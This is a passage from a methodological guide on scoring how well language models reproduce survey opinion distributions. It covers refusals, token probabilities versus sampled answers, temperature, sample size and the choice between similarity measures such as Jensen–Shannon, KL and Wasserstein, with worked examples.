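The share of respondents who answer "don't know" also depends on how the interviewer asked. In many polls the interviewer records "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it, and fewer people give that answer than when it is offered as an option. A prompt that lists "don't know" as a lettered option, as in GlobalOpinionQA, may therefore offer the model a choice that the respondents never heard. The survey's questionnaire usually shows which answers interviewers were told not to read out, and a researcher should check it before adding "don't know" to a prompt.

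Reporting refusals separately is the best default, since it shows both the refusal rate and the distribution of the answers given, and lets readers calculate the score with refusals either left out or counted as "don't know". Counting them as "don't know" makes sense only when survey respondents were also offered that option and the aim is to compare how often the model and the public give no answer.

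### Questions that drop out

Refusals also affect which questions a study uses. Libovický left out questions about income, health and personal experience because models would probably reject them, and reworded others in more general terms. He then removed questions that were missing from some of the survey's language versions, which left 143 prompts. Leaving out a question about the respondent's income is reasonable because a model has none, but the exclusions limit the conclusion to agreement on impersonal questions. People's answers to questions about their own lives may differ between countries in other ways.

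If a study removes questions after seeing the replies, the questions that remain depend on the model. In Röttger and colleagues' test without a forced choice, this would have left 4 propositions for Llama 2 7B and 47 for Mistral 7B version 0.1, so the two models' valid answers could be compared on at most 4 propositions. If models tend to decline on the most contested topics, the remaining questions will also be the easier ones.

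Missing answers can cluster by format as well as by topic. In Wang's simulation of the European Social Survey, about 98 per cent of the planned responses were usable in three of the four main conditions. In the fourth, where Llama 3.1 8B had to predict how a described person would answer, only 76 per cent were usable. A response counted as usable only if the human answer was valid and the program could read the model's answer, so invalid human answers accounted for some of the missing 2 per cent in the other conditions. The additional missing responses in the fourth condition were on questions with wide response scales. Wang concluded that this condition could not show whether predicting a person's answer works differently from playing the person, because the usable responses to the two prompts no longer covered the same mix of questions.

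The simplest safeguard is to compare all models and countries on the questions that every model answered, and to list the excluded questions. A researcher can also calculate how much the missing answers could change a model's average. Suppose a model answered 76 of 100 questions, with an average similarity of 0.80. Similarity on each missing question must lie between 0 and 1, so the average for all 100 lies between 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.61 and 0.61 + 0.24 = 0.85. If the model had answered 98 questions with the same average similarity, the range would be 0.78 to 0.80.

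## Token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages

After choosing the questions and deciding how to treat refusals, the researcher has to turn the model's output into percentages. Token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages can give very different results for the same model and question.

Each method has a step that is easy to overlook. With token probabilities, researchers have to add the probabilities of variants of the same answer, such as "A" with and without a leading space, before rescaling. With sampled answers, they have to divide each option's count by the number of usable replies, not the number of requests. They also have to rescale stated percentages that don't add up to 100.

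| | Access needed | Requests per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the model's next token | 1 |
| Sampled answers | Written replies and, ideally, control over the temperature | Dozens to hundreds |
| Stated percentages | Written replies | 1, plus a few repeats |

Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters its developer has published, on their own hardware and read the probability of every token. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) notes that many commercial providers return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and that OpenAI returns the top 20. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) also requests the top 20 and describes this as a widely adopted convention. Neither paper establishes that the newest commercial models return token probabilities at all, and availability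 may differ between models from the same provider, so researchers need to check the documentation for the exact model before planning a study. Sampled answers and stated percentages can be collected from any model that returns text.

### Letters missing from the top 20

If an option letter isn't among the 20 tokens returned, the researcher has to estimate its probability. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* uses a rule from Santurkar and colleagues that divides the probability not assigned to those 20 tokens equally among the missing letters, but gives none of them a higher probability than the least likely letter returned.

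Suppose a question has four options. The list shows "A" at 0.60, "B" at 0.25 and "C" at 0.05, and the 20 listed tokens sum to 0.96. "D" is missing, so the rule gives it the remaining 0.04, which is below the cap of 0.05. Rescaling raises the share for "D" to 4.3 per cent.

This rule can greatly overstate the probability of an answer outside the top 20 tokens. Such an answer cannot be more likely than the 20th token. If the 20th token has a probability of 0.0005, "D" has at most that probability, and the rule has overstated its share by a factor of about 80 or more. Using the 20th token's probability as the cap would avoid this error.

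The same study gives every option an equal share when no option letter appears in the list. This records a failure to measure the model's answer as an evenly divided opinion, which scores well against a divided population. Marking the question as missing is safer.

### When token probabilities and sampled answers should agree

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3, and always stops after one letter. At temperature 1 the software draws the letter with exactly these probabilities, so about 70 per cent of a large number of replies will be "A". In this case, sampling only estimates the token probabilities, which the model already gives directly.

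This holds if the prompt is identical, the option letter is the first thing the model writes, the temperature is 1 and the software doesn't exclude unlikely tokens. But instruction-tuned models often open with other words or reason before giving the letter.

A model might give "A" a probability of 0.03, "B" 0.01 and all other tokens 0.96. Rescaling the two letters' probabilities to sum to 1 gives 75 per cent A and 25 per cent B, the same result as for a model that gives the letters 0.75 and 0.25. But only 40 in 1,000 sampled replies from the first model would open with either letter. The other 960 would open with words such as "Sure" or "Based on" and might choose an option later. If 70 per cent of those chose B and the rest A, the full count would be 318 for A and 682 for B, so B would lead instead of A.

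Reporting the total probability on the option letters takes no extra work and shows how much probability a study has discarded by ignoring other tokens. Ahnert and colleagues tested one method that starts the model's reply with "My answer is" and reads the next token, and another that allows the model to produce only tokens from the listed options. These methods make a letter more likely, but they don't show what the model would have written unaided.

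Models that write out their reasoning before answering raise a further problem. Their probability for an answer is an average over all the reasoning they might produce:

P(answer) = sum over possible reasoning texts of P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

If a model's reasoning leads firmly to A in 60 per cent of runs and firmly to B in the rest, the token probabilities after any single run will show near-certainty for one letter. Only an average over many runs will show the 60 to 40 split. Ahnert and colleagues read token probabilities after the reasoning in reasoning models. Because this method needs many runs to recover the split, it loses most of its computational advantage over sampling.

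### How often the first token and the written answer differ

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured the disagreement between a model's most probable option letter and the option chosen in its written reply. They tested six instruction-tuned models, three from the Llama 2 family and three from Mistral, on 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues. They asked each question ten times with its options shuffled, and used a classifier trained on hand-labelled replies to identify the option chosen in each written reply.

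The two differed in 66.2 per cent of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 13.3 per cent for the 70-billion version. Refusals caused part of the mismatch, but a considerable share remained without them. Stricter instructions to begin with a letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models.

The design helps explain these figures. The software wrote each reply by always choosing the most likely token, so a reply that opened with an option letter opened with the most probable one. A mismatch could arise only if the reply opened with something else, or if it named one letter but settled on another option. The mismatch rate therefore largely measures how often a model opens with something other than an option letter.

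An example in the prompt can also distort the first token. When Wang and colleagues showed the models a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave "C" about 85 per cent of the time for the largest Llama 2 model. When the prompt included no example and only an instruction to start with a letter, the figure was 32.1 per cent. The written answers were spread more evenly. Replacing the example's answer with "A/B/C" moved the answers towards A and B.

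A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether written answers are also more robust to changes in the prompt. It used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The table shows how much the answers varied, measured by entropy, when the researchers shuffled the options. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer.

| | Mismatch (per cent) | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
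|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 10.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were clearly steadier than token probabilities in the three models with high mismatch rates, and about as steady in the fourth. In the two models with mismatch rates above 50 per cent, written answers also favoured particular letters less than token probabilities did, even after the probabilities were statistically corrected for label bias.

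The first token did poorly partly because some models didn't begin with the answer letter. The Llama 2 models always opened with a token for a blank space, and Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" before giving its letter. Reading the second or third token instead made the results slightly more robust, but still less robust than the written answers.

The robustness results apply less directly to opinions, since a model that has learned the right answer to an exam question can be expected to keep giving it. The earlier study also tested opinion questions, where written answers were more consistent in five of the six models. However, refusals made up as much as 51.4 per cent of Llama 2 7B's replies and may account for some of its consistency, because a model that refuses under every order of the options counts as perfectly consistent.

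Both papers describe models from 2023 and early 2024, so their mismatch rates should not be applied to current systems. More recent evidence from Ahnert and colleagues still favours written answers among larger open models. They compared each method's answers across four versions of the option list, with options given as letters or full text and in forward or reversed order. In models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement between versions (kappa) was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model wrote one option in a fixed format, and 0.76 when it answered freely and then classified its own reply. No method exceeded 0.34 in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

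### Temperature and greedy decoding

Temperature changes the answer distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

new share of an option = p^(1/T) / sum of p^(1/T) over all options

Sampling at a temperature T of 0.5 squares each option's probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives option A a probability of 0.8 and the other option 0.2, the squares are 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.94 and 0.06. As T approaches 0, the leading option's probability approaches 1.

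*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) lists earlier survey studies that used temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, and describes 0.7 as the usual compromise. The table applies these temperatures to the same 0.8 to 0.2 model and uses the Jensen–Shannon measure to score the results against a public that favours A by 60 to 40.

| Temperature | Share for A (per cent) | Similarity |
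|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 99.9 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 87.9 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.81 |

The similarity ranges from 0.51 to 0.81 depending on the temperature, although the model is the same. Scores from two studies that used different temperatures therefore aren't comparable, even if everything else matches.

Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Libovický used a total of 0.9 with a temperature of 0.7. If the software applies the temperature first, an 83 to 17 split between two options becomes about 91 to 9. The leading option then exceeds 0.9 by itself, so the other never appears, however many samples are drawn.

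Greedy decoding, which corresponds to temperature 0, always takes the most likely token. With one-letter answers, it produces a single option instead of a distribution. A model split 51 to 49 between two options gives the same result as one split 99 to 1, and repeating the question adds no information.

With longer replies, greedy decoding produces a single text, which may lead to an untypical answer. Libovický used greedy decoding to repeat his comparison with Americans. The table shows the resulting mean squared differences beside the earlier ones from sampled answers.

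| | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Justified, greedy | Justified, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |

Greedy answers were further from Americans' answers than sampled answers were in all eight comparisons. The two methods differed most for Mistral with justifications, where the difference from Americans was 0.188 with greedy decoding and 0.022 with sampling. In Libovický's comparison between countries, 0.022 is about as large as the difference between two Western countries, and 0.188 is larger than the difference between the United States and Iran.

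For example, suppose that on a scale from 1 to 10, 40 per cent of a model's replies are 1, 30 per cent are 5 and 30 per cent are 6, and that the human average is 4. The model's average is 3.7, so its squared difference from the human average is only about 0.001 when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. The model's most common answer is 1, which gives a squared difference of 0.111.

Whether reasoning seems to help also depends on the decoding method. Justifications improved the results for Mistral and Qwen with sampling but worsened them with greedy decoding. Ahnert and colleagues, however, found no consistent improvement from reasoning, and *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that explicit reasoning prompts worsened the match between distributions across model families. The tasks differ, since Libovický's models answered general questions without a persona, while Ahnert's had to predict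 the answers of particular people. Researchers who want to use reasoning should therefore first compare results with and without it on their own task.

### Which method comes closest to survey results

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models to reproduce a group's answers to a question from a description of the group and sometimes its answers to five similar questions. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey of how likely people were to read particular books.

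Besides token probabilities and stated percentages, the researchers asked the model for a sequence of 30 letters in a single reply, each standing for one simulated respondent. The model can take its earlier letters into account, which it can't do when 30 answers are sampled separately. The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers, where lower is better.

| | Stated percentages | 30-letter sequence | Token probabilities |
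|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | Not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | Not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Stated percentages were the most accurate for every model. Token probabilities did worse than giving each option an equal share, which scored 0.363.

Sequences are subject to sampling error, which the table doesn't separate out. Meister and colleagues calculate that 30 draws from the true human distribution would still differ from it by 0.115 on average. Even so, they found a large gap between what models could state about a group's answers and what they could reproduce one letter at a time. The error was 9 per cent higher with sequences than with stated percentages for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 44 per cent higher for Claude Opus.

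A test with an imaginary coin shows that missing knowledge is not the only cause. The prompt gave the probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities were still far from the given probability, but its 30-letter sequences and the percentages it stated came much closer.

Much of the problem is that the token probabilities are too concentrated. When Meister and colleagues flattened them by adjusting the temperature, GPT-4's distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273, slightly lower than the distance for its sequences. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the options, so GPT-4's original probabilities must have contained useful information about the group that their concentration had hidden. The adjustment barely helped Llama 3, whose distance fell from 0.495 to 0.469.

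Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how groups would answer the OpinionQA and book questions. The guesses had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. The researchers were not impressed by GPT-4's smaller distance, because people are known to be poor at guessing the opposing party's views and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

Ahnert and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with eight methods, ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated responses. The models read descriptions of real respondents to American and German surveys and predicted each person's vote or answers on social change. Making the model write one option in a fixed format was generally best for predicting individuals. For predicting the distribution of answers in a group, the best method overall was to have the model state percentages for each described person,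 which the researchers then averaged across the group.

Compared with first-token probabilities, stated percentages reduced the total variation distance by 0.219 for the 2017 German election and 0.296 for the 2025 German election. For the 2016 American election, the reduction was only 0.028 and not statistically significant. Several other methods did slightly better than stated percentages on the 2025 election, including one that had the model reason before choosing an option. Ahnert and colleagues recommend against token probabilities, although their results cover only political questions in two Western countries and only instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

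*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same general tendency across nine tasks that compare distributions, except that models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do better when they answered repeatedly as individuals. Models that were good at one method were usually good at the other, so the choice of method may change the scores more than the models' ranking.

Sampled answers and stated distributions can differ drastically when a question has many possible answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests to Llama 3.3 70B for a single travel destination produced only two different places, while one request for a distribution produced 35. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two results was 0.61 at temperature 1 and 0.64 at 0.2, so raising the temperature barely reduced the gap. Two places are too few to describe where a whole population travels,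 though the list of 35 may also be inaccurate.

### Choosing a method for the purpose

Stated percentages do so well in these comparisons because the comparisons mostly measure how well a method uses the model's knowledge of a population to predict what people would say, not the position the model would take itself. Liu and colleagues warn that a score based only on distance can favour a distribution that sampling from the model would never produce.

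Sampling replies at the product's own settings is the natural way to measure the positions that users receive. Token probabilities can replace sampled replies if the option letters hold nearly all the probability and a check on some of the questions shows that the written answers agree with them. These conditions are most likely to hold for models that answer with a single letter. Base models often don't follow instructions well enough to give a readable reply, so token probabilities may be the only practical method for them.

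A simulated sample needs one answer per described person. Sampling from the model provides this directly, but the coin test suggests that a model may be bad at producing the right mix of answers. Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for percentages and drawing the individual answers from them with a random number generator. This corrects the spread of answers within each group, but it can't add differences between individuals that the percentages don't contain.

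### How many answers to sample

A small sample of answers lowers the similarity score even for a model whose true probabilities exactly equal the population's shares. The shares in the sample will differ from the population's by chance, and any difference makes the Jensen–Shannon distance greater than zero.

The size of the effect follows from two steps. For small gaps between two distributions,

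divergence ≈ sum of (gap² / share) / (8 ln 2)

An option with true share p has a sampled share with variance p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p gives (1 − p)/n, and adding this up over all k options gives (k − 1)/n. The average divergence is therefore

(k − 1) / (8 n ln 2)

With five options and 30 answers, the average divergence is 4 / (8 × 30 × 0.693) = 0.024, and its square root is 0.155. With 100 answers, the divergence is 0.0072 and the square root is 0.085. The average distance is slightly smaller than the square root of the average divergence, so the perfect model scores about 0.85 with 30 answers and 0.92 with 100.

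The square root makes the loss so large. Without it, the same model would score about 0.97 and 0.99. The square root also means halving the loss takes four times as many answers. The table gives a perfect model's average similarity when all options are equally popular, with a correction for small samples.

| Answers sampled | 2 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
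| 100 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this loss, because chance differences can only increase a perfect model's distance from the survey distribution. With 30 answers to each of 1,498 five-option questions, a perfect model's average score would be 0.85, with very little random error.

Sampling lowers the measured similarity less for models that match the population badly. With 30 sampled answers to a five-option question, a true similarity of 0.80 is measured as roughly 0.74, and one of 0.50 as about 0.48. Sampling also has little effect on the score of a model that nearly always picks the same option, since its answers hardly vary. Small samples therefore lower scores most for models whose answers are as varied as people's, and make the differences between good and bad models look smaller than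 they are.

Libovický's experiments point to similar sample sizes. The mean squared difference settled to within 0.005 after about 100 answers, while the KL divergence needed several hundred. Of the 25 earlier studies he lists, only four sampled 100 answers per question, while seven sampled one and three decoded greedily.

An estimate based on 100 sampled answers still has sampling error, which the reported uncertainty should include. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked each model 100 times how important God is in life, on a scale from 1 to 10, for each of 63 demographic profiles. Their confidence intervals include sampling error from the survey but not from the model's 100 answers. On their normalised Wasserstein distance, sampling 100 answers can shift the result by up to about 0.04 on average. This matters little for small groups, whose intervals were up to about 0.30 wide. For the largest groups,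 the intervals were narrower than 0.05, so leaving out the model's sampling error could make the results look more precise than they are.

A researcher can measure the loss by drawing random samples from the reference distribution, each the same size as the model's sample of answers, and scoring them against that distribution. The mean of these scores is what a perfect model would get on average, and the researcher should report it next to the tested model's score. All the models in a comparison should also have the same number of usable answers per question.

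Sampling 100 answers to every OpinionQA question takes 149,800 replies. If token probabilities are available, researchers can instead sample 100 answers to each of 150 randomly chosen questions, which takes 15,000 replies, and check whether the results agree with the token probabilities. If they do, researchers can use token probabilities for the remaining questions, which avoids sampling error from the model.

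## Choosing a similarity measure

Once the model's answers are in percentages, the researcher needs a formula that turns their difference from the population's answers into one number. Researchers have not settled on a formula. Libovický lists 25 earlier studies and names a measure for 16 of them. Five used accuracy, three a squared difference, two an absolute difference and two the Wasserstein distance. The other four each used a different measure: the KL divergence, a Jensen–Shannon measure, a correlation and an index from genetics.

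The choice of similarity measure can determine which model scores best. Suppose people answer a question on a four-point scale, from "a great deal" to "not at all", in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. One model's answers are split 25, 30, 25 and 20 per cent. Another model always answers "a fair amount", the second option, and a third always answers "a great deal".

| | Spread model | Always "a fair amount" | Always "a great deal" |
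|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon similarity | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 1 − total variation | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Wasserstein similarity | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.11 | infinite | infinite |
| Squared difference of means (lower is better) | 0.018 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Accuracy on the most common answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the three models ranks first on at least one measure. The two models that never vary their answer also reverse their relative order between the Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein rows.

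The formulas behind the table are as follows, with P(o) for the model's share of an option and Q(o) for the population's:

- Jensen–Shannon similarity = 1 − the Jensen–Shannon distance
- KL(Q, P) = sum of Q(o) × log₂( Q(o) / P(o) )
- Total variation = ½ × sum of |P(o) − Q(o)|
- Wasserstein distance = sum of |F(i) − G(i)| over all options but the last, where F(i) and G(i) are the shares of the model's and the population's answers that fall on option i or an earlier one. Dividing by the number of steps on the scale and subtracting from 1 gives the similarity.
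- Squared difference of means = (mean of P − mean of Q)², with the scale converted to run from 0 to 1
- Accuracy = 1 if P and Q have the same most common option, and 0 otherwise

### Distance and divergence

Taking the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or leaving it out, gives very different similarities:

| Divergence | 1 − divergence | 1 − distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
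| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The abbreviation JSD can stand for either Jensen-Shannon divergence or Jensen-Shannon distance, and papers mix them up. A reader who confuses the two could mistake a mediocre match for an excellent one. Durmus and colleagues state that GlobalOpinionQA uses 1 minus the distance. Libovický calls his measure a divergence in the text and a distance in the key to his table.

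Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven open models to predict how countries answered the World Values Survey. They report "1−JSD", define JSD as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and say that Durmus and colleagues used the same measure, but these claims cannot all be right.

The size of the paper's scores suggests that they are based on distance rather than divergence. Its best trained model averages 0.826. If that were 1 minus the divergence, the distance on a typical question would be about 0.42. Americans and Russians differ sharply on whether democracy or a strong economy matters more, yet the distance between them is only 0.375. A model trained on survey results would probably get closer than that. This is an inference from the numbers, so it is worth checking the code before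 comparing other scores with the paper's.

On a single question, the square root never changes which model is closer. It can do so once the researcher averages over questions:

| | Divergence, question 1 | Divergence, question 2 | Average of 1 − divergence | Average of 1 − distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.960 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.955 | 0.85 |

Model A scores better by divergence and model B by distance, because taking the square root gives small gaps more weight. A model that is slightly off on every question scores worse by distance than one that is exactly right on some questions and clearly wrong on others.

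Unlike the divergence, the distance has the mathematical advantage that the value between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their values to a third. Suppose two populations unanimously choose opposite answers, and a model splits evenly between them. The divergence between the populations is 1, but the divergence between the model and each population is only 0.31, for a total of 0.62. The distance between the populations is also 1, but the model is 0.56 from each, for a total of 1.12. The distance is therefore the better choice for mapping models and countries, or for reasoning from one gap to another.

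### Gaps on common and rare options

With total variation, a gap of 5 percentage points costs the same on every option.

The Jensen–Shannon distance penalizes a gap more heavily when the option is rare. Suppose 50 per cent of people choose the first option on a two-option question and the model gives it 55 per cent. The similarity, which is one minus the distance, is 0.96. If nobody chooses the first option and the model gives it 5 per cent, the similarity is 0.84. One minus total variation is 0.95 in both cases. The heavier penalty makes sense if it matters that one user in 20 reads an opinion that nobody in the country holds, but it makes less sense if the poll was too small to measure rare opinions.

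Chi-square divergence takes this much further by dividing each squared gap by the population's share:

χ²(P, Q) = sum of (P(o) − Q(o))² / Q(o)

An 8-point gap adds 0.016 to chi-square on an option that 40 per cent of people choose, and 0.32 on one that 2 per cent choose. An invented example with four options shows how this difference can reverse a ranking. The last column gives chi-square converted to a score between 0 and 1 by the formula 1/(1 + χ²).

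| | Shares (per cent) | Jensen–Shannon similarity | Chi-square score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50, 30, 18, 2 | | |
| Model C | 30, 50, 18, 2 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Model D | 46, 28, 16, 10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Model C reverses the order of the two main answers. Model D is close to the survey on every option except the rare one, which accounts for almost all of its chi-square divergence.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* found such a reversal in practice. Six models estimated how 20 practitioners had answered a survey on handling security alarms. The models scored as close to the practitioners on 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the chi-square score showed large mismatches for most of them and ranked them in a markedly different order. The study attributes this to models giving too much probability to rare answers. Leaving out the square root also raised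 the Jensen–Shannon scores.

The study treats the Jensen–Shannon result as relative similarity and the chi-square result as absolute fit, but both measures compare the same pairs of distributions and differ mainly in how much weight they put on rare answers. With 20 respondents, the frequencies of rare answers are estimated from very little data. If 5 per cent of all practitioners hold a view, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the 20 does, and the chi-square formula then divides by zero. The study provides good evidence that the choice of measure affects the ranking, but it doesn't show that the chi-square ranking is better.

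### Empty options and smoothing

KL divergence is infinite when a model never gives an answer that some people give. Suppose people split 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent across four options, and 100 sampled answers from a model split 60, 30, 10 and 0. If Q is the human distribution and P is the model's, the last term of KL(Q, P) is 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0), which makes the whole divergence infinite even though the model is roughly right.

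The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small amount to every option and rescaling the shares to add up to 1. The result then depends on how much the researcher adds:

| Added to each option | Model's share of the last option | KL(Q, P) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | infinite |
| One answer | 0.96% | 0.08 |
| A hundredth of an answer | 0.01% | 0.40 |
| A probability of one in ten billion | almost 0 | 1.40 |

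The model's 100 answers are the same in every row. A tiny constant produces the largest divergence, even though it hardly alters the shares. In the last row, the empty option contributes more to the divergence than the other three combined. The Jensen–Shannon similarity for the same answers is 0.82 with no smoothing and hardly changes with either of the smaller amounts, but adding a whole answer to each option raises it to 0.87.

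If a researcher uses KL with sampled answers, adding 0.5 or 1 to each option's count is a reasonable default, because an option that never appeared in 100 samples may still have a probability of 1 or 2 per cent. The researcher should report the amount added. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) assigns options missing from a list of the 200 most likely tokens the lowest score on that list, which has the same effect as smoothing.

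The order of the two distributions also matters. KL(Q, P) penalizes a model for leaving out part of the population, and it becomes infinite when the model never gives an answer that some people chose. KL(P, Q) instead penalizes answers that nobody chose, and only those make it infinite. For the example above, it is 0.10 without smoothing. The two directions can differ considerably even for real populations. In Libovický's comparison of countries, the KL divergence between the United States and Britain is 0.07 one way and 0.15 the other.

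His paper doesn't say how he handled zero probabilities. Some of his results come from greedy decoding, which gives every option but one a probability of zero. His KL divergences for these answers are finite, so he must have either smoothed the model's distribution or put it first in the formula.

KL is more useful for training than for reporting. Cao and colleagues compared training a Llama 3 model to reduce KL(Q, P) with training it to reduce the Jensen–Shannon or Wasserstein measure. KL training gave the best results even by their "1−JSD" score. For African countries left out of training, on questions the model had seen, KL training scored 0.881 and Jensen–Shannon training scored 0.790.

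### Ordered scales

All the measures in the last two sections ignore the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues gave this as their reason for using the Wasserstein distance in OpinionQA. In their example, everyone surveyed answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, while one model answers "a fair amount" and another answers "not at all". Measures that ignore order score the two models the same, but the Wasserstein distance scores the first as closer to the survey.

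| Share of answers up to and including | "A great deal" | "A fair amount" | "Not much" | Wasserstein distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Model that says "a fair amount" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |
| Model that says "not at all" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 − 3/3 = 0 |

Suppose every survey respondent picks the option at one end of an ordered scale, while one model always picks the next option and another always picks the opposite end. Both models have a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0, a total variation of 1 and an infinite KL divergence, since neither ever gives the respondents' answer. Only the Wasserstein distance is larger for the second model, because it accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale.

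The difference between the two measures grows with the length of the scale. If every respondent answers 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 and a model always answers 8, the Wasserstein similarity is 0.89 and the Jensen–Shannon similarity is 0.

Zhao and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA and the Jensen–Shannon distance for GlobalOpinionQA. They argue that GlobalOpinionQA's questions do not generally have ordered options and that the dataset doesn't supply scale values. The missing scale values are a real obstacle, because someone would have to assign them by hand, but the claim about order is doubtful. Both sample questions at the start of Durmus and colleagues' paper have scales from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and most of the World Values Survey questions that Williams and colleagues used have naturally ordered options too. Durmus and colleagues also say that their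 method would work with other measures.

### What the Wasserstein distance assumes

To calculate a Wasserstein distance, the researcher has to give every answer option a position on a line. Santurkar and colleagues number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, which makes every step the same size. One OpinionQA question asks how often people worry about their debts, with the options "every day", "almost every day", "sometimes", "rarely" and "never". If everyone surveyed answers "almost every day", a model that always answers "every day" and one that always answers "sometimes" are both one step off and score 0.75. If the options were instead placed at 30, 25, 8, 2 and 0 days a month, the first model would score 0.83 and the second 0.43.

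Nobody knows the true positions of the answer options on most scales, so equal spacing is a sensible starting point. A researcher can repeat the calculation with a second plausible set of positions, and should distrust any difference between models that depends on the spacing.

Scale length also affects the score. A model that misses by one step scores 0 on a two-option question, 0.67 on a four-point scale and 0.89 on a ten-point scale. When a study averages over questions of different lengths, the longer scales tend to raise the average. Moderate answers also have an advantage. A model that splits its answers evenly between the two middle options of a four-point scale can never score below 0.5, however people responded, while a model that always picks one end can score 0.

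Hedging answers, such as "neither" or "about the same", need their own rule. When the last option other than "refused" is a hedge, Santurkar and colleagues place it at the mean of the other positions. For example, "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" have positions 1, 2 and 1.5.

This is a sensible way to keep "neither" from counting as an extreme, but it has two side effects:

- The published formula divides the distance by the number of options minus one, which is 2 here, although the two ends are only 1 apart. If everyone says "very good" and the model says "very bad", the similarity is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 instead of 0. Unless the code uses another divisor, no model can score below 0.5 on such a question. Dividing by the actual length of the scale would fix this.
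- A hedge can land on top of another option. Santurkar and colleagues list one question's answers as "helping a lot", "helping a little", "hurting a lot" and "neither helping nor hurting". The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, which is also the position of "helping a little". A model that always said "helping a little" would perfectly match a population that always said "neither".

The OpinionQA paper gives no rule for placing "don't know" or "not sure" on the answer scale, though some questions offer one of these as the last option. Placing these answers in the middle of the scale would count people without an opinion as moderates.

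### Means and most common answers

Comparing means is simple and works well when opinion clusters around one point, but it fails when opinion is divided. If half a population answers 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answers 10, the mean is 5.5. A model that answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half has the same mean, so the squared difference between the means is 0, even though the model never gives an answer that anyone in the population gave. For the same two distributions, the Jensen–Shannon similarity is 0 and the Wasserstein similarity is 0.56.

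Squared differences are also hard to interpret, but taking the square root turns them back into a distance on the scale. Libovický's lowest value for a model compared with Americans, 0.022, corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.15 of the scale, or 1.3 points on a scale from 1 to 10. His figure of 0.009 for the United States and Britain corresponds to about 0.9 points. Squaring also gives large gaps more weight, so a gap of 0.3 on one question counts as much as gaps of 0.1 on nine questions.

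Accuracy on the most common answer measures only whether a model picks that answer, so it does not penalise a model for ignoring minority views. Santurkar and colleagues point out that text-davinci-003 would have looked highly representative of Democrats by this measure.

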